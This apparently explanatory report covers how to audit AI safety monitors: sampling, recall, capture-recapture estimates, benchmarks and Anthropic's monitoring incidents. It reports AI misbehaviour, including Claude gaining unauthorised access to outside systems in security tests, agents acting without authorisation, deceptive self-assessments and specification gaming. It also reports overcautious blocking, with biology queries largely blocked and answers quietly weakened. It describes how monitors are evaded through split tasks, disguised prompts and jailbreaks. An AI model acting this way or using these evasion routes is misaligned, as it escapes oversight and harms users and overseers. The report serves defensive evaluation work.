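Many systems also have a second filter between the monitor and the reviewers, and the auditor needs to sample what that filter discards. Anthropic uses one in monitoring its internal agents, and researchers then manually review about 50 agent runs a week. According to thezvi, the filter cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives. Thezvi considers this tolerable if the losses are random, since enough cases would remain to reveal a problem. It would be much worse if the filter reliably discarded one kind of misbehaviour, or if an agent could learn to trick it. Grading a sample of the discards by type and severity would show whether the losses are concentrated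 in particular kinds of misbehaviour.

### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier, free to vetted organisations, that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (OpenAI, 2026) lists additional internal signals for severe subcategories among the training details. All CSAM is serious, so severity here can only determine which cases people investigate first. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) names prioritising cases as one of the main uses of these classifiers. A separate severity signal suits that purpose better than a confidence score.

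The model card reports results for the classifier on a fixed test set and in live use, and it covers live precision separately. The distinction matters because precision falls as the base rate of abusive images falls. If a classifier flags 90% of abusive images and 0.1% of all others, 47% of its flags will be correct when one upload in 1,000 is abusive, but fewer than 1% will be correct when one in 100,000 is.

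Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) summarises an evaluation on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. With the same number found from 52% of the flags, each flag would be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, close to OpenAI's own figure of about two. So a better classifier can reduce flags without reducing catches. But the two tools may not catch the same abusive images, so an operator would have to grade any that only the old tool flagged to check that they weren't unusually severe.

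Results from companies that tested the classifier early are harder to compare. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that rate also depends on the company's rules for banning people. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall for one kind of material. Another platform can't use any of these figures to predict its own precision.

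Overall recall can also hide large differences between groups of victims. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the main signal flagged 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the model card. The classifier missed images of Black children about two and a half to four times as often as images of children in those groups. Severity grades alone would not have revealed this, so an audit also needs to break down recall by victim group.

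Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the gap carries over to real life only if the test images are representative. OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier on past cases from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that receives reports of abuse. Somebody had already discovered the abuse in these cases, so recall may be lower for abuse that nobody has reported.

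### Why random samples miss serious cases

The strict threshold in the earlier example misses 6 serious violations in every million conversations. A random sample of 10,000 conversations will contain 0.06 of these misses on average, so there is a 94% chance that graders will find none. Finding none is weak evidence that the monitor misses few, because even if it missed 300 serious violations per million, 50 times as many, graders would still find none about one time in 20.

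Graders would have to read about 500,000 conversations from a long stream of such traffic to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. At a minute each, this would take more than 8,000 hours.

The same 10,000 conversations would contain about 16 minor violations that the monitor missed. Nearly every miss that random audits find is minor, so they also have an overdiagnosis problem.

Random sampling is still useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. Thezvi criticises Anthropic for excluding agent steps that use no tools from its internal monitoring, and argues that every output should have a small chance of review so that no activity is predictably exempt. One Anthropic monitor covers a quarter of the potentially impactful actions by common coding agents. Anthropic also checks 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use and, less consistently, 0.02% of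 all traffic. Each case found represents about 500 cases at the 0.2% rate and about 5,000 at the 0.02% rate. A single serious case in such a sample could be a fluke or the first sign of a very large problem, and the operator would need to search the rest of that traffic to find out which.

### Better places to look

Conversations that score just below the threshold are a good place to start looking for misses. In the example, the band between the two thresholds contains 4 of the 6 serious misses, which is one in about 1,470 conversations, compared with one in 167,000 across all traffic. The operator can grade this band without blocking anyone, to find out what a looser threshold would catch before adopting it.

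The other two misses are among the nearly one million conversations that score below the loose threshold, which this method never samples. If attackers disguise their requests well, most of the misses could be in that group. Sampling near the threshold therefore gives only a minimum for the number of misses, and that minimum is least informative when attackers are skilled.

The operator can probe the low scores directly with planted test cases. The operator writes, say, 50 serious conversations, sends them through the live system and counts how many it flags. If it flags 40, recall on the planted cases is 80%. That figure will be too high if the writers model their tests on cases the monitor has already caught, so it is better to get some of the tests from people whose job is to evade the monitor. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, tested Anthropic's internal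 monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. According to thezvi, none were as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about.

A planted case can also test what happens after the monitor flags it, including whether it reaches a reviewer and whether the reviewer recognises it as serious. The operator has to leave planted cases out of its ordinary statistics. It also has to keep them out of the monitor's training data, or later tests will be too easy.

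Outside reports reveal failures that neither the monitor's designers nor its testers imagined. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a tip Anthropic received in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that gives software direct access to a model, and had used it for work outside their assignments. The route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it the day it found out. Companies can also share information with each other. OpenAI, for example, has joined Lantern, a programme through which platforms exchange signals about child sexual exploitation.

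For each outside report, the auditor should look up the score the monitor gave the conversation. A score just under the threshold suggests that the threshold is too strict, while a very low score suggests a blind spot. If there is no score, the monitor never read the conversation. The auditor can't calculate recall from these reports, however, because they come mainly from people who noticed that something had gone wrong.

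### Estimating the total from two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. An auditor can do the same with two detectors. Suppose the monitor finds 14 serious cases, a separate detector finds 10 in the same traffic, and 7 cases are in both sets. The monitor found 7 of the second detector's 10, which suggests that it finds 70% of all serious cases. Its 14 catches would then be 70% of the total:

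estimated total = (14 × 10) ÷ 7 = 20.

Together, the detectors have found 17 different cases, so about three remain undetected. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of 5 would have given a total of 28, and an overlap of 9 a total of about 16. The auditor also has to confirm and grade the cases from both detectors in the same way, because a false positive in either set raises the estimate.

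The calculation assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that the monitor is no more likely to find a case the other detector found than one it missed. Suppose there are really 40 serious cases, and both detectors miss 20 of them because they are in a language neither handles well. The monitor could still find 14 of the remaining 20 and the other detector 10, with 7 in common. The auditor would again estimate a total of 20, and conclude that the monitor's recall was 70% when it was 35%.

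Detectors that specialise in different cases produce the opposite error. If one looked for blatant requests and the other for patterns across accounts, they might share only 2 cases, and the estimate would be 70.

Shared blind spots are the more likely problem when both detectors are language models reading the same text. Anthropic monitors its internal agents with two Claude models, one that reads only the agents' output and one that also reads the prompts. Comparing their catches would be informative, but two models from the same family probably miss some of the same things, so it would be safer to treat the resulting total as a minimum. A detector that uses a different kind of evidence, such as payment records or reports from other companies, is closer to being independent.

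### Anthropic's scan of contractor chats

An operator that discovers its monitor has not been checking some traffic may have to search all of that traffic. Anthropic did this in 2026, after finding that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people used the platforms to converse with models or rate their answers, producing about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of flags. The Next Web reports these figures from Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026.

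Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during those months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about 9 for every million exchanges. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges would most likely have contained none of them.

| Source of the transcripts | Flagged as high risk | Reported as read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None |
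| Red-teaming, in which testers pose as attackers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, although a handful were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

About 95% of the flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's staff or from red-teaming. A tester's request for help with a pathogen could score 10 on the scale in *MME-Safety* and still endanger nobody. The scan may have classified the content of nearly all these transcripts correctly, but knowing who wrote them mattered more for judging the harm.

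The evidence is strongest for the 62 transcripts from everyone else, because staff read them all, and weaker for the red-teaming transcripts. If 34 of those 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20. The red-teaming group also deserves particular suspicion because Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Dangerous requests from such a person would have looked like ordinary work.

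These readings also can't measure how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. It read only what people had typed, and a task split into innocent questions might stand out only when read together with the model's answers. To measure the scan's recall, Anthropic could hide known dangerous conversations among the transcripts and repeat the scan. A second scan by a different developer's model, with the answers included, would allow a two-detector estimate of how many were missed.

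Anthropic said the discovery made it think other such gaps were more likely. Thezvi draws a similar lesson, and suggests that someone who claims to have got around a classifier may well have found a route where it wasn't running. An audit that starts with a monitor's flags can't find such a route, so the auditor has to start by listing every way people and agents can reach the model, then send a planted case through each one.

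## What published tests show about severity and detection

To test overdiagnosis directly, researchers would loosen one monitor's threshold and grade the severity of everything it newly flagged. Most published tests measure something related, such as recall at different levels of harm or how often monitors flag requests that the model refuses anyway.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic has built a monitor in which Claude reviews its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a model called Claude Fable 5. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier had rated high priority.

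After each response, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

Having Claude assess a conversation it has just processed adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article. The increase is small because the intermediate results are still in memory, whereas a separate classifier has to read the whole conversation again. Some separate classifiers use nearly a quarter of an operator's computing power.

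Self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations the stronger classifier flags but 94% of those it marks as high priority, so the cases it misses are disproportionately lower priority. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 conversations and marks 100 of them as high priority. Self-assessment would flag 780 of the 1,000, including 94 of the 100. High-priority conversations would make up 12% of its catches but less than 3% of its 220 misses. The 100 is invented, but with any other number, the high-priority share would still be about 4.4 times as large among the catches as among the misses.

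A lower threshold can only add true catches from among those misses, so the new catches would on average be much less serious than the ones the monitor already makes. It would also add many false positives. If high-priority conversations were as rare as the serious violations in the earlier example, at 20 per million, the monitor would miss about one high-priority conversation per million. Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% would flag about 10,000 more harmless conversations per million and find at most that one case.

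This calculation treats the stronger classifier's labels as correct, so the 94% measures how often one model agrees with another. Suppose 100 conversations are serious, but the stronger classifier gives high priority to only 60 of them. Self-assessment would flag about 56 of the 60. If it flagged none of the other 40, its true recall for serious cases would be 56%, but the test would still show 94%. The labels can also make the monitor look worse than it is, because a real violation that only Claude flagged would count as a false positive.

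Claude is likely to share a stronger model's mistakes because it learned to write these assessments from that model. If the stronger model doesn't recognise some kind of harm, Claude probably won't either. 凤凰网 describes two stages of training. Anthropic first trained Claude on examples written by Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that had been given all the safety rules. It then rewarded Claude for using the right format, flagging the right conversations, naming the correct category and subcategory of harm, recording refusals accurately, and giving a priority close to the stronger model's.

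Claude seemed to recognise kinds of harm missing from its training examples. When Anthropic removed all the examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud, the monitor's recall for the missing kind hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. The small model that Yang and colleagues retrained did much worse on misbehaviour outside its training data. Size may explain some of the difference. When Anthropic tested self-assessment on four sizes of model, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. The 96% is higher than Fable 5's result, so the two figures probably come from different test sets. Even so, the comparison across sizes shows that a more capable monitor can find many more violations at the same false-positive rate.

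Since June 2026, Anthropic has used self-assessment to find accounts for its safety team to review, rather than to block requests. In a test, real-time blocking reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker knows which message to reword. Anthropic collects the flags without telling the user, groups them by organisation every night, and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the team. Large customers could reach that threshold by chance. If just one harmless conversation in 1,000 received a high-risk flag, a customer with 5,000 harmless conversations a day would average five false flags daily.

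Grouping works best against persistent offenders. In one investigation, the system found more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. A far weaker monitor might also have found this customer, since flagging 1% of the violations would have produced more than 1,000 flags. Recall for individual conversations matters more when someone needs only one answer to do serious harm.

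### Harmful requests, plain and disguised

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, varied both how harmful a request was and how well it hid its purpose. Their test set, BELLS, has 330 benign, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, with 30 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories. The researchers also made more than 5,000 disguised prompts by changing the form of the text, placing requests in fictional scenarios, or having another model reword them.

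The paper compares monitors sold or published to detect harmful prompts with general language models asked only to label each prompt harmful or benign. In its main table, the headings for plain and disguised prompts appear to be swapped, because the averages across the 11 categories match the other column. The figures below correct for this.

| Monitor | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Disguised harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
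|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked for a label | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek V3, asked for a label | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo, from NVIDIA | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard, from ProtectAI | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

LLM Guard missed almost every undisguised harmful request but caught most of the disguised ones, so it was probably detecting the disguise rather than the harm. It flagged none of the benign prompts, so an operator who worried only about false positives would have thought it excellent. Mariaccia and colleagues found that LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard, a similar monitor, distinguished poorly between benign and harmful content, especially in disguised prompts.

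A monitor like this is very prone to overdiagnosis. It may flag a harmless question inside a jailbreak but miss a plain request for help with a crime.

The overall BELLS score partly hides how few plain harmful prompts LLM Guard catches. Half of the score is for avoiding false positives, a quarter is for catching plain harmful prompts and a quarter is for catching disguised ones. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 0.5. LLM Guard scores 0.70, ahead of a monitor called LangKit that catches more than a hundred times as many plain harmful prompts.

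Borderline prompts don't count towards the score, because people disagree about whether they are harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues consider a moderate detection rate ideal for these prompts. Their examples include a question about where to get a free copy of Photoshop and one about how the model feels about abortion. The first might be a minor violation, but the second raises a contested topic that most policies would allow. The three levels of harm therefore aren't a severity scale for violations, and a monitor's detection rate on borderline prompts doesn't measure its recall for minor violations.

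The results for each category of harm are more useful for judging severity. GPT-4 flagged all 30 requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and 97% of those about hacking, but only 70% of those about disinformation and 30% of those in the "expert advice" category. Its average of roughly 85% therefore understates how well it detects the most dangerous requests. All six general models that the researchers asked to label the requests caught every weapons request.

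Llama Guard 4, Meta's content moderation monitor, flagged 87% of the fraud requests but only 70% of the weapons requests. Lakera Guard flagged 90% of the hacking requests and 63% of the weapons requests. An operator who chose either monitor for its average detection rate would get worse protection against weapons requests, where the potential harm was greatest.

Thirty prompts are too few to measure very high recall. A monitor that misses 9% of weapons requests on average would still catch all 30 about 6% of the time. The prompts were also blunt, and a skilled attacker would be unlikely to send them as written. GPT-4 also had an advantage because the researchers used it for the first round of labelling, although two human experts then reviewed the borderline and harmful prompts.

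Mariaccia and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they used. Their broader finding, that capable general models make good monitors, is consistent with Anthropic's results from larger and smaller versions of Claude. They also found that models often answered requests they could identify as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such requests, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A model may therefore still be able to flag a dangerous question it has just answered.

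### Conversations in which the model refuses

When a monitor flags a conversation containing a harmful request, it may be reacting to the request or to the agent's response. The Oxford benchmark from Pramod and colleagues separates these two cases by including conversations in which the agent refuses.

The researchers took 548 split attacks that the agent had carried out and made three copies of each, 1,644 in all. Each copy is identical to the original until the agent refuses. The agent refuses at what would have been its first harmful step in one copy, just before committing to the user's final goal in another, and at a random point between the two in the third.

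Pramod and colleagues count any flag as a false positive when the agent refuses at the first harmful step, because the agent never does anything harmful. With most of the models they tried, even monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals, far above the 10% limit for ordinary harmless conversations. Still, a randomly chosen real attack scored higher than a randomly chosen refusal 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model.

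Another monitor read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind the requests. With every model except the smallest, it treated the agent's refusal to help as strong evidence of misuse, giving it an average suspicion score between 8.0 and 9.3 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Refusals could easily make up most of a monitor's flags. Suppose users make 1,000 harmful requests, and the agent immediately refuses 900 and carries out the other 100. A monitor that flags 40% of the refusals and 94% of the successful attacks would raise 360 flags for refusals and 94 for attacks, so refusals would account for about four out of five flags.

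It's debatable whether all 360 cases are false positives, since many could be serious attempts that got harmless answers. The Oxford benchmark grades only whether the agent's behaviour was harmful, so it can't show how many of the refused requests were worth a reviewer's time. Anthropic's self-assessment records refusals separately, which makes it possible to count both refusals and harmful behaviour.

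Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations and found that detection of prompt injection depended heavily on what the monitor was asked to judge. The monitor that judged the intent behind the whole conversation did little better than chance (AUROC 0.52) because it reacted to the hidden instruction whether or not the agent obeyed it. When the researchers gave the same model the same conversation but asked it to judge the agent's current action, its AUROC rose to 0.985, and it caught 99.7% of the attacks within the 10% limit on false positives.

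The same change lowered recall on split attacks only slightly, from 95.6% to 94.3%. The operator could therefore remove many flags for failed attacks and lose almost none for successful ones. But it would no longer know who was attempting the failed attacks unless it tracked attempts in some other way.

The refusal results depend on knowing exactly where the first harmful step occurs. Claude Opus 5 labelled that step, and when another model labelled 40 of the conversations, the two picked the same message only 67.5% of the time. If the agent had already done something harmful before the labelled step, some of the flags counted as false positives would be correct. A single model, Gemma 4, also wrote all the agents' messages and tool results. Real refusals might look different, and real attackers would adapt to the monitor, which the benchmark doesn't simulate.

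### Monitors for model misbehaviour

AutoMonitor-Bench, from Yang and colleagues, tests whether monitors can recognise a model's own misbehaviour. It contains 1,505 pairs of responses, each showing the same task done once with misbehaviour and once without. A monitor that reacts only to the topic will therefore either miss the bad response or wrongly flag the good one.

The samples fall into three groups. In the largest, the model breaks an explicit rule, for example by complying with a harmful request or writing insecure code. In another, it follows a misleading hint. The researchers kept these cases only if the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested. The remaining samples show specification gaming, and two experts had to agree that the model was exploiting a loophole, not merely incompetent.

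Miss rates for 22 language models used as monitors ranged from less than 10% to about 70%. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed few cases but raised somewhat more false alarms. Two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models flagged a large share of harmless responses. Monitors with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates.

A correlation of that size means that one rate accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the other. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast kept both rates fairly low, while many models did worse on both than at least one competitor. An operator using one of those weaker models could catch more misbehaviour with fewer false alarms by replacing it with a model that does better on both, whereas lowering the threshold would catch more misbehaviour but also add false alarms.

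The monitors also did better when the model misbehaved more openly. They were best at spotting broken rules, where the offending text is usually easy to see. They often missed cases where the model had followed a misleading hint, but rarely raised false alarms about it. Detection of specification gaming fell in between and varied widely between monitors.

Yang and colleagues also tried requiring the monitor to quote evidence for each accusation. For broken rules, this reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms. The researchers suggest that the requirement encouraged monitors to read too much into quotable text. It helped little with misleading hints, whose influence may be spread across a whole line of reasoning with no single sentence to quote. An operator who saw a quotation attached to each extra flag could easily think the monitor had become more careful.

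Half of the samples contain misbehaviour, so a monitor's precision on the benchmark would be far higher than in real use, where misbehaviour is much rarer. The researchers also kept only cases they could verify, which probably makes the test easier than real monitoring, where serious deception may not leave such clear evidence.

### Grading deception

AutoMonitor-Bench labels each response as misbehaviour or not, but doesn't grade severity. Its three groups don't indicate severity either, because the same kind of misbehaviour can be minor or serious. Insecure code might expose a hospital's records or sit unused in a homework exercise, and a model that follows a wrong hint might get a practice maths problem or a dosage calculation wrong.

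Grading the severity of a lie requires knowing what it concealed and who relied on it. An agent that says it checked 40 links when it checked 38 has told a minor lie if nobody needed the other two. Telling a reviewer that its code is safe after deliberately adding a flaw is serious, even if someone spots the flaw before release. Lies that make other misbehaviour harder to find, such as a false denial that the agent deleted a log, also deserve a high severity grade because the agent could use the same lie to hide something much worse.

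Minor lies are still evidence about the model. Every copy of a model shares the same training, so a small deception in one conversation may recur in thousands of others, whereas a user who pastes in an old jailbreak tells the operator little about other users. A sudden rise in minor lies could be worth a reviewer's time even if a single one might not be. An operator can record each lie's severity and track how often that kind of lie occurs.

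When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor in simulated coding tasks, it counted higher-severity misbehaviour separately. But it counted only what the monitor flagged, so the comparison doesn't show what share of serious deception the monitor caught. Test cases with planted lies of known severity could measure that.

According to 凤凰网, self-assessment has recorded agents taking actions that users hadn't authorised, but a model capable of deceiving a user could also lie in its assessment. We therefore can't infer the method's recall for deception by Claude from its 94% recall for high-priority misuse.

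Developers also have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so one company's count of serious jailbreaks is hard to compare with another's. Anthropic noted the lack of a shared standard when it published its own framework for Fable 5, and asked researchers, companies and governments for criticism.

### Widening a search for serious incidents

BELLS tests each monitor at a single setting, and neither the Oxford benchmark nor AutoMonitor-Bench grades violations by severity, so none of the three can show how serious the extra flags are when a threshold is lowered. Anthropic expanded its search for cybersecurity incidents in stages and reported the severity of what it found, which provides a different kind of evidence.

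Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. In August 2026, Anthropic realised that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and found the fourth incident among them.

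It then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Where an operator looks for extra cases can matter far more than how many flags it adds. The first expansion covered transcripts that Anthropic had overlooked, and they contained a serious incident. There was good reason to expect trouble there, because the transcripts came from the same kind of test as the first three incidents. The search that followed produced 9.2 million flags but no new serious cases.

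The larger search was still useful, since it would have been reckless to assume there were only four cases. Anthropic ruled out others of similar or worse severity, but not less serious ones. The first stage selected transcripts for signs of internet access, not misbehaviour, so Claude would never have reviewed an agent that lied to its user or sabotaged a task offline.

Finding the four known incidents again was a useful check, like planting test cases, but four is a small number. A search that found only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. All four also came from security tests built by the same outside partner, so a search could reliably find incidents like these and still miss serious ones of other kinds.

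## What extra flags cost reviewers and users

In the earlier example, loosening the threshold adds 5,894 flags for every million conversations and catches four more serious cases. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, the extra flags take 491 hours to review, or about 123 hours per additional serious case. At the strict threshold, reviewers spend about three hours per serious case.

An operator with enough money can hire more reviewers to handle extra flags, but a fall in reviewers' accuracy is harder to fix. Research outside AI suggests that people get worse at spotting something when they rarely see it. Extra flags also affect users, with consequences ranging from a weaker answer to a police investigation.

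### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner.

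Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that many of these misses were response errors, made when people who had answered "no" dozens of times in a row pressed the key too quickly. When people could correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* that the effect persisted in harder searches.

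Trained professionals also miss rare targets. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped test mammograms into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a session where half the cases were cancer, they missed 12%.

Errors like these could cancel out the benefit of a looser threshold. If reviewers missed 10% of the 14 serious cases flagged at the strict threshold and 30% of the 18 flagged at the loose one, they would find 12.6 on average at either threshold, but would read 12 times as many flags at the loose one.

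The percentages from these experiments don't transfer directly to monitoring. People searching an image have to notice an object within seconds, but a reviewer can spend several minutes on a conversation and may have the monitor's explanation to help. Reviewers are also more likely to misjudge what they read than to overlook it. After a hundred rude poems and harmless chemistry questions, a reviewer may read the first lines of a dangerous request and assume it is harmless too.

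The effect also depends on what reviewers are looking for. At the strict threshold, 81% of flags are real violations, so a reviewer who only has to confirm that a rule was broken sees targets often. At the loose threshold, 22% are real violations. Serious cases are rare among the flags at both thresholds, so reviewers could be missing some even before the operator loosens the threshold, and planting serious cases among the flags would show how many.

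### Alert fatigue

People also stop responding to warnings that are usually unimportant. Prescribing software in hospitals warns doctors about allergies, high doses and drugs that interact. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed research on these warnings in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of them. Many of the overrides were reasonable, because the warning didn't matter for that patient. But doctors who get used to dismissing warnings may also dismiss an important one.

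In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder they received during a patient's visit. At that rate, three extra reminders would cut acceptance to about a third of its original level. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats.

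The hospital findings apply best to monitors that interrupt users, for example by asking a developer to approve an agent's action. Like a doctor who gets a warning, the developer is trying to do something else, whereas a safety reviewer's whole job is to read flags. A developer who has approved 50 harmless file changes may well approve the 51st without reading it.

Security analysts are closer to safety reviewers because they spend their shifts checking alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed analysts for *99% False Positives*. The analysts attributed most of the excess alarms to what the researchers call benign triggers. A benign trigger is an alarm that correctly detects its target behaviour when that behaviour has a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running a scan. A more accurate detector would still raise these alarms, just as a more accurate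 safety monitor would still flag trivial violations.

### Reporting systems with too many reports

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the police, received about 36 million of them in 2023. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) found in the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Safety Reporting System* that police forces couldn't keep up and struggled to decide which reports to investigate first. Two reports could look nearly identical, although one would lead to a child who was being abused and the other to someone who had shared a picture as a bad joke. Platforms often left out details that would have helped investigators tell them apart.

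Banks have a similar problem with money-laundering alerts. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017, their systems raised about 16 million alerts, from which the banks filed more than 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, about 4% of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If the average was also 4%, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry. The banks have an interest in showing that the rules are wasteful. The 4% also probably understates how many reports were useful, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it.

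In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2011) explains why banks would report so much. Governments fine banks for failing to report money laundering but not for filing useless reports. Raising the fines can make enforcement worse, because a bank then does best to report anything remotely suspicious, and the authorities can no longer tell which cases the bank thinks are serious.

An AI developer has similar incentives, since a missed attack could lead to disaster and lawsuits, while a blocked homework question leads to a complaint. But banks send their reports to somebody else, whereas a developer that reviews its own flags pays for the extra work and has a reason to limit it. When a flag only reroutes a request automatically, the developer needs no reviewer, and most of the burden falls on the user.

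### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier fired, the user saw a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A harmless question that triggered a classifier could therefore still get a decent answer, while an attacker would get much less help.

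At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts every fallback, including those for dangerous requests, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also averages over all users, most of whom never ask about biology. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the classifier fired in nearly all of them, biologists would see fallbacks almost constantly and the average could still be below 5%.

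Most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the blocking as a running joke among users. Some users also reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

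The fallbacks also made the model hard to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't always tell whether Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 was answering, and gives a fallback rate of 100% on a test called ProgramBench. A customer comparing models could have paid for Fable 5 and judged it by Opus 4.8's answers.

Users reacted most angrily to a safeguard they couldn't see. Fortune (2026) reported that a paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card, which describes its safety testing, revealed that the model would quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Someone building infrastructure for training large models could get a deliberately worse answer and rely on it.

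Anthropic soon promised to make these fallbacks visible. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic concluded that hiding the safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff". The number of false positives was therefore a poor measure of the harm to users, because a hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one. A user who sees a notice can reword the question, check the answer or try another model.

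### More flags in July, fewer in August and September

Days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic suspended both. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

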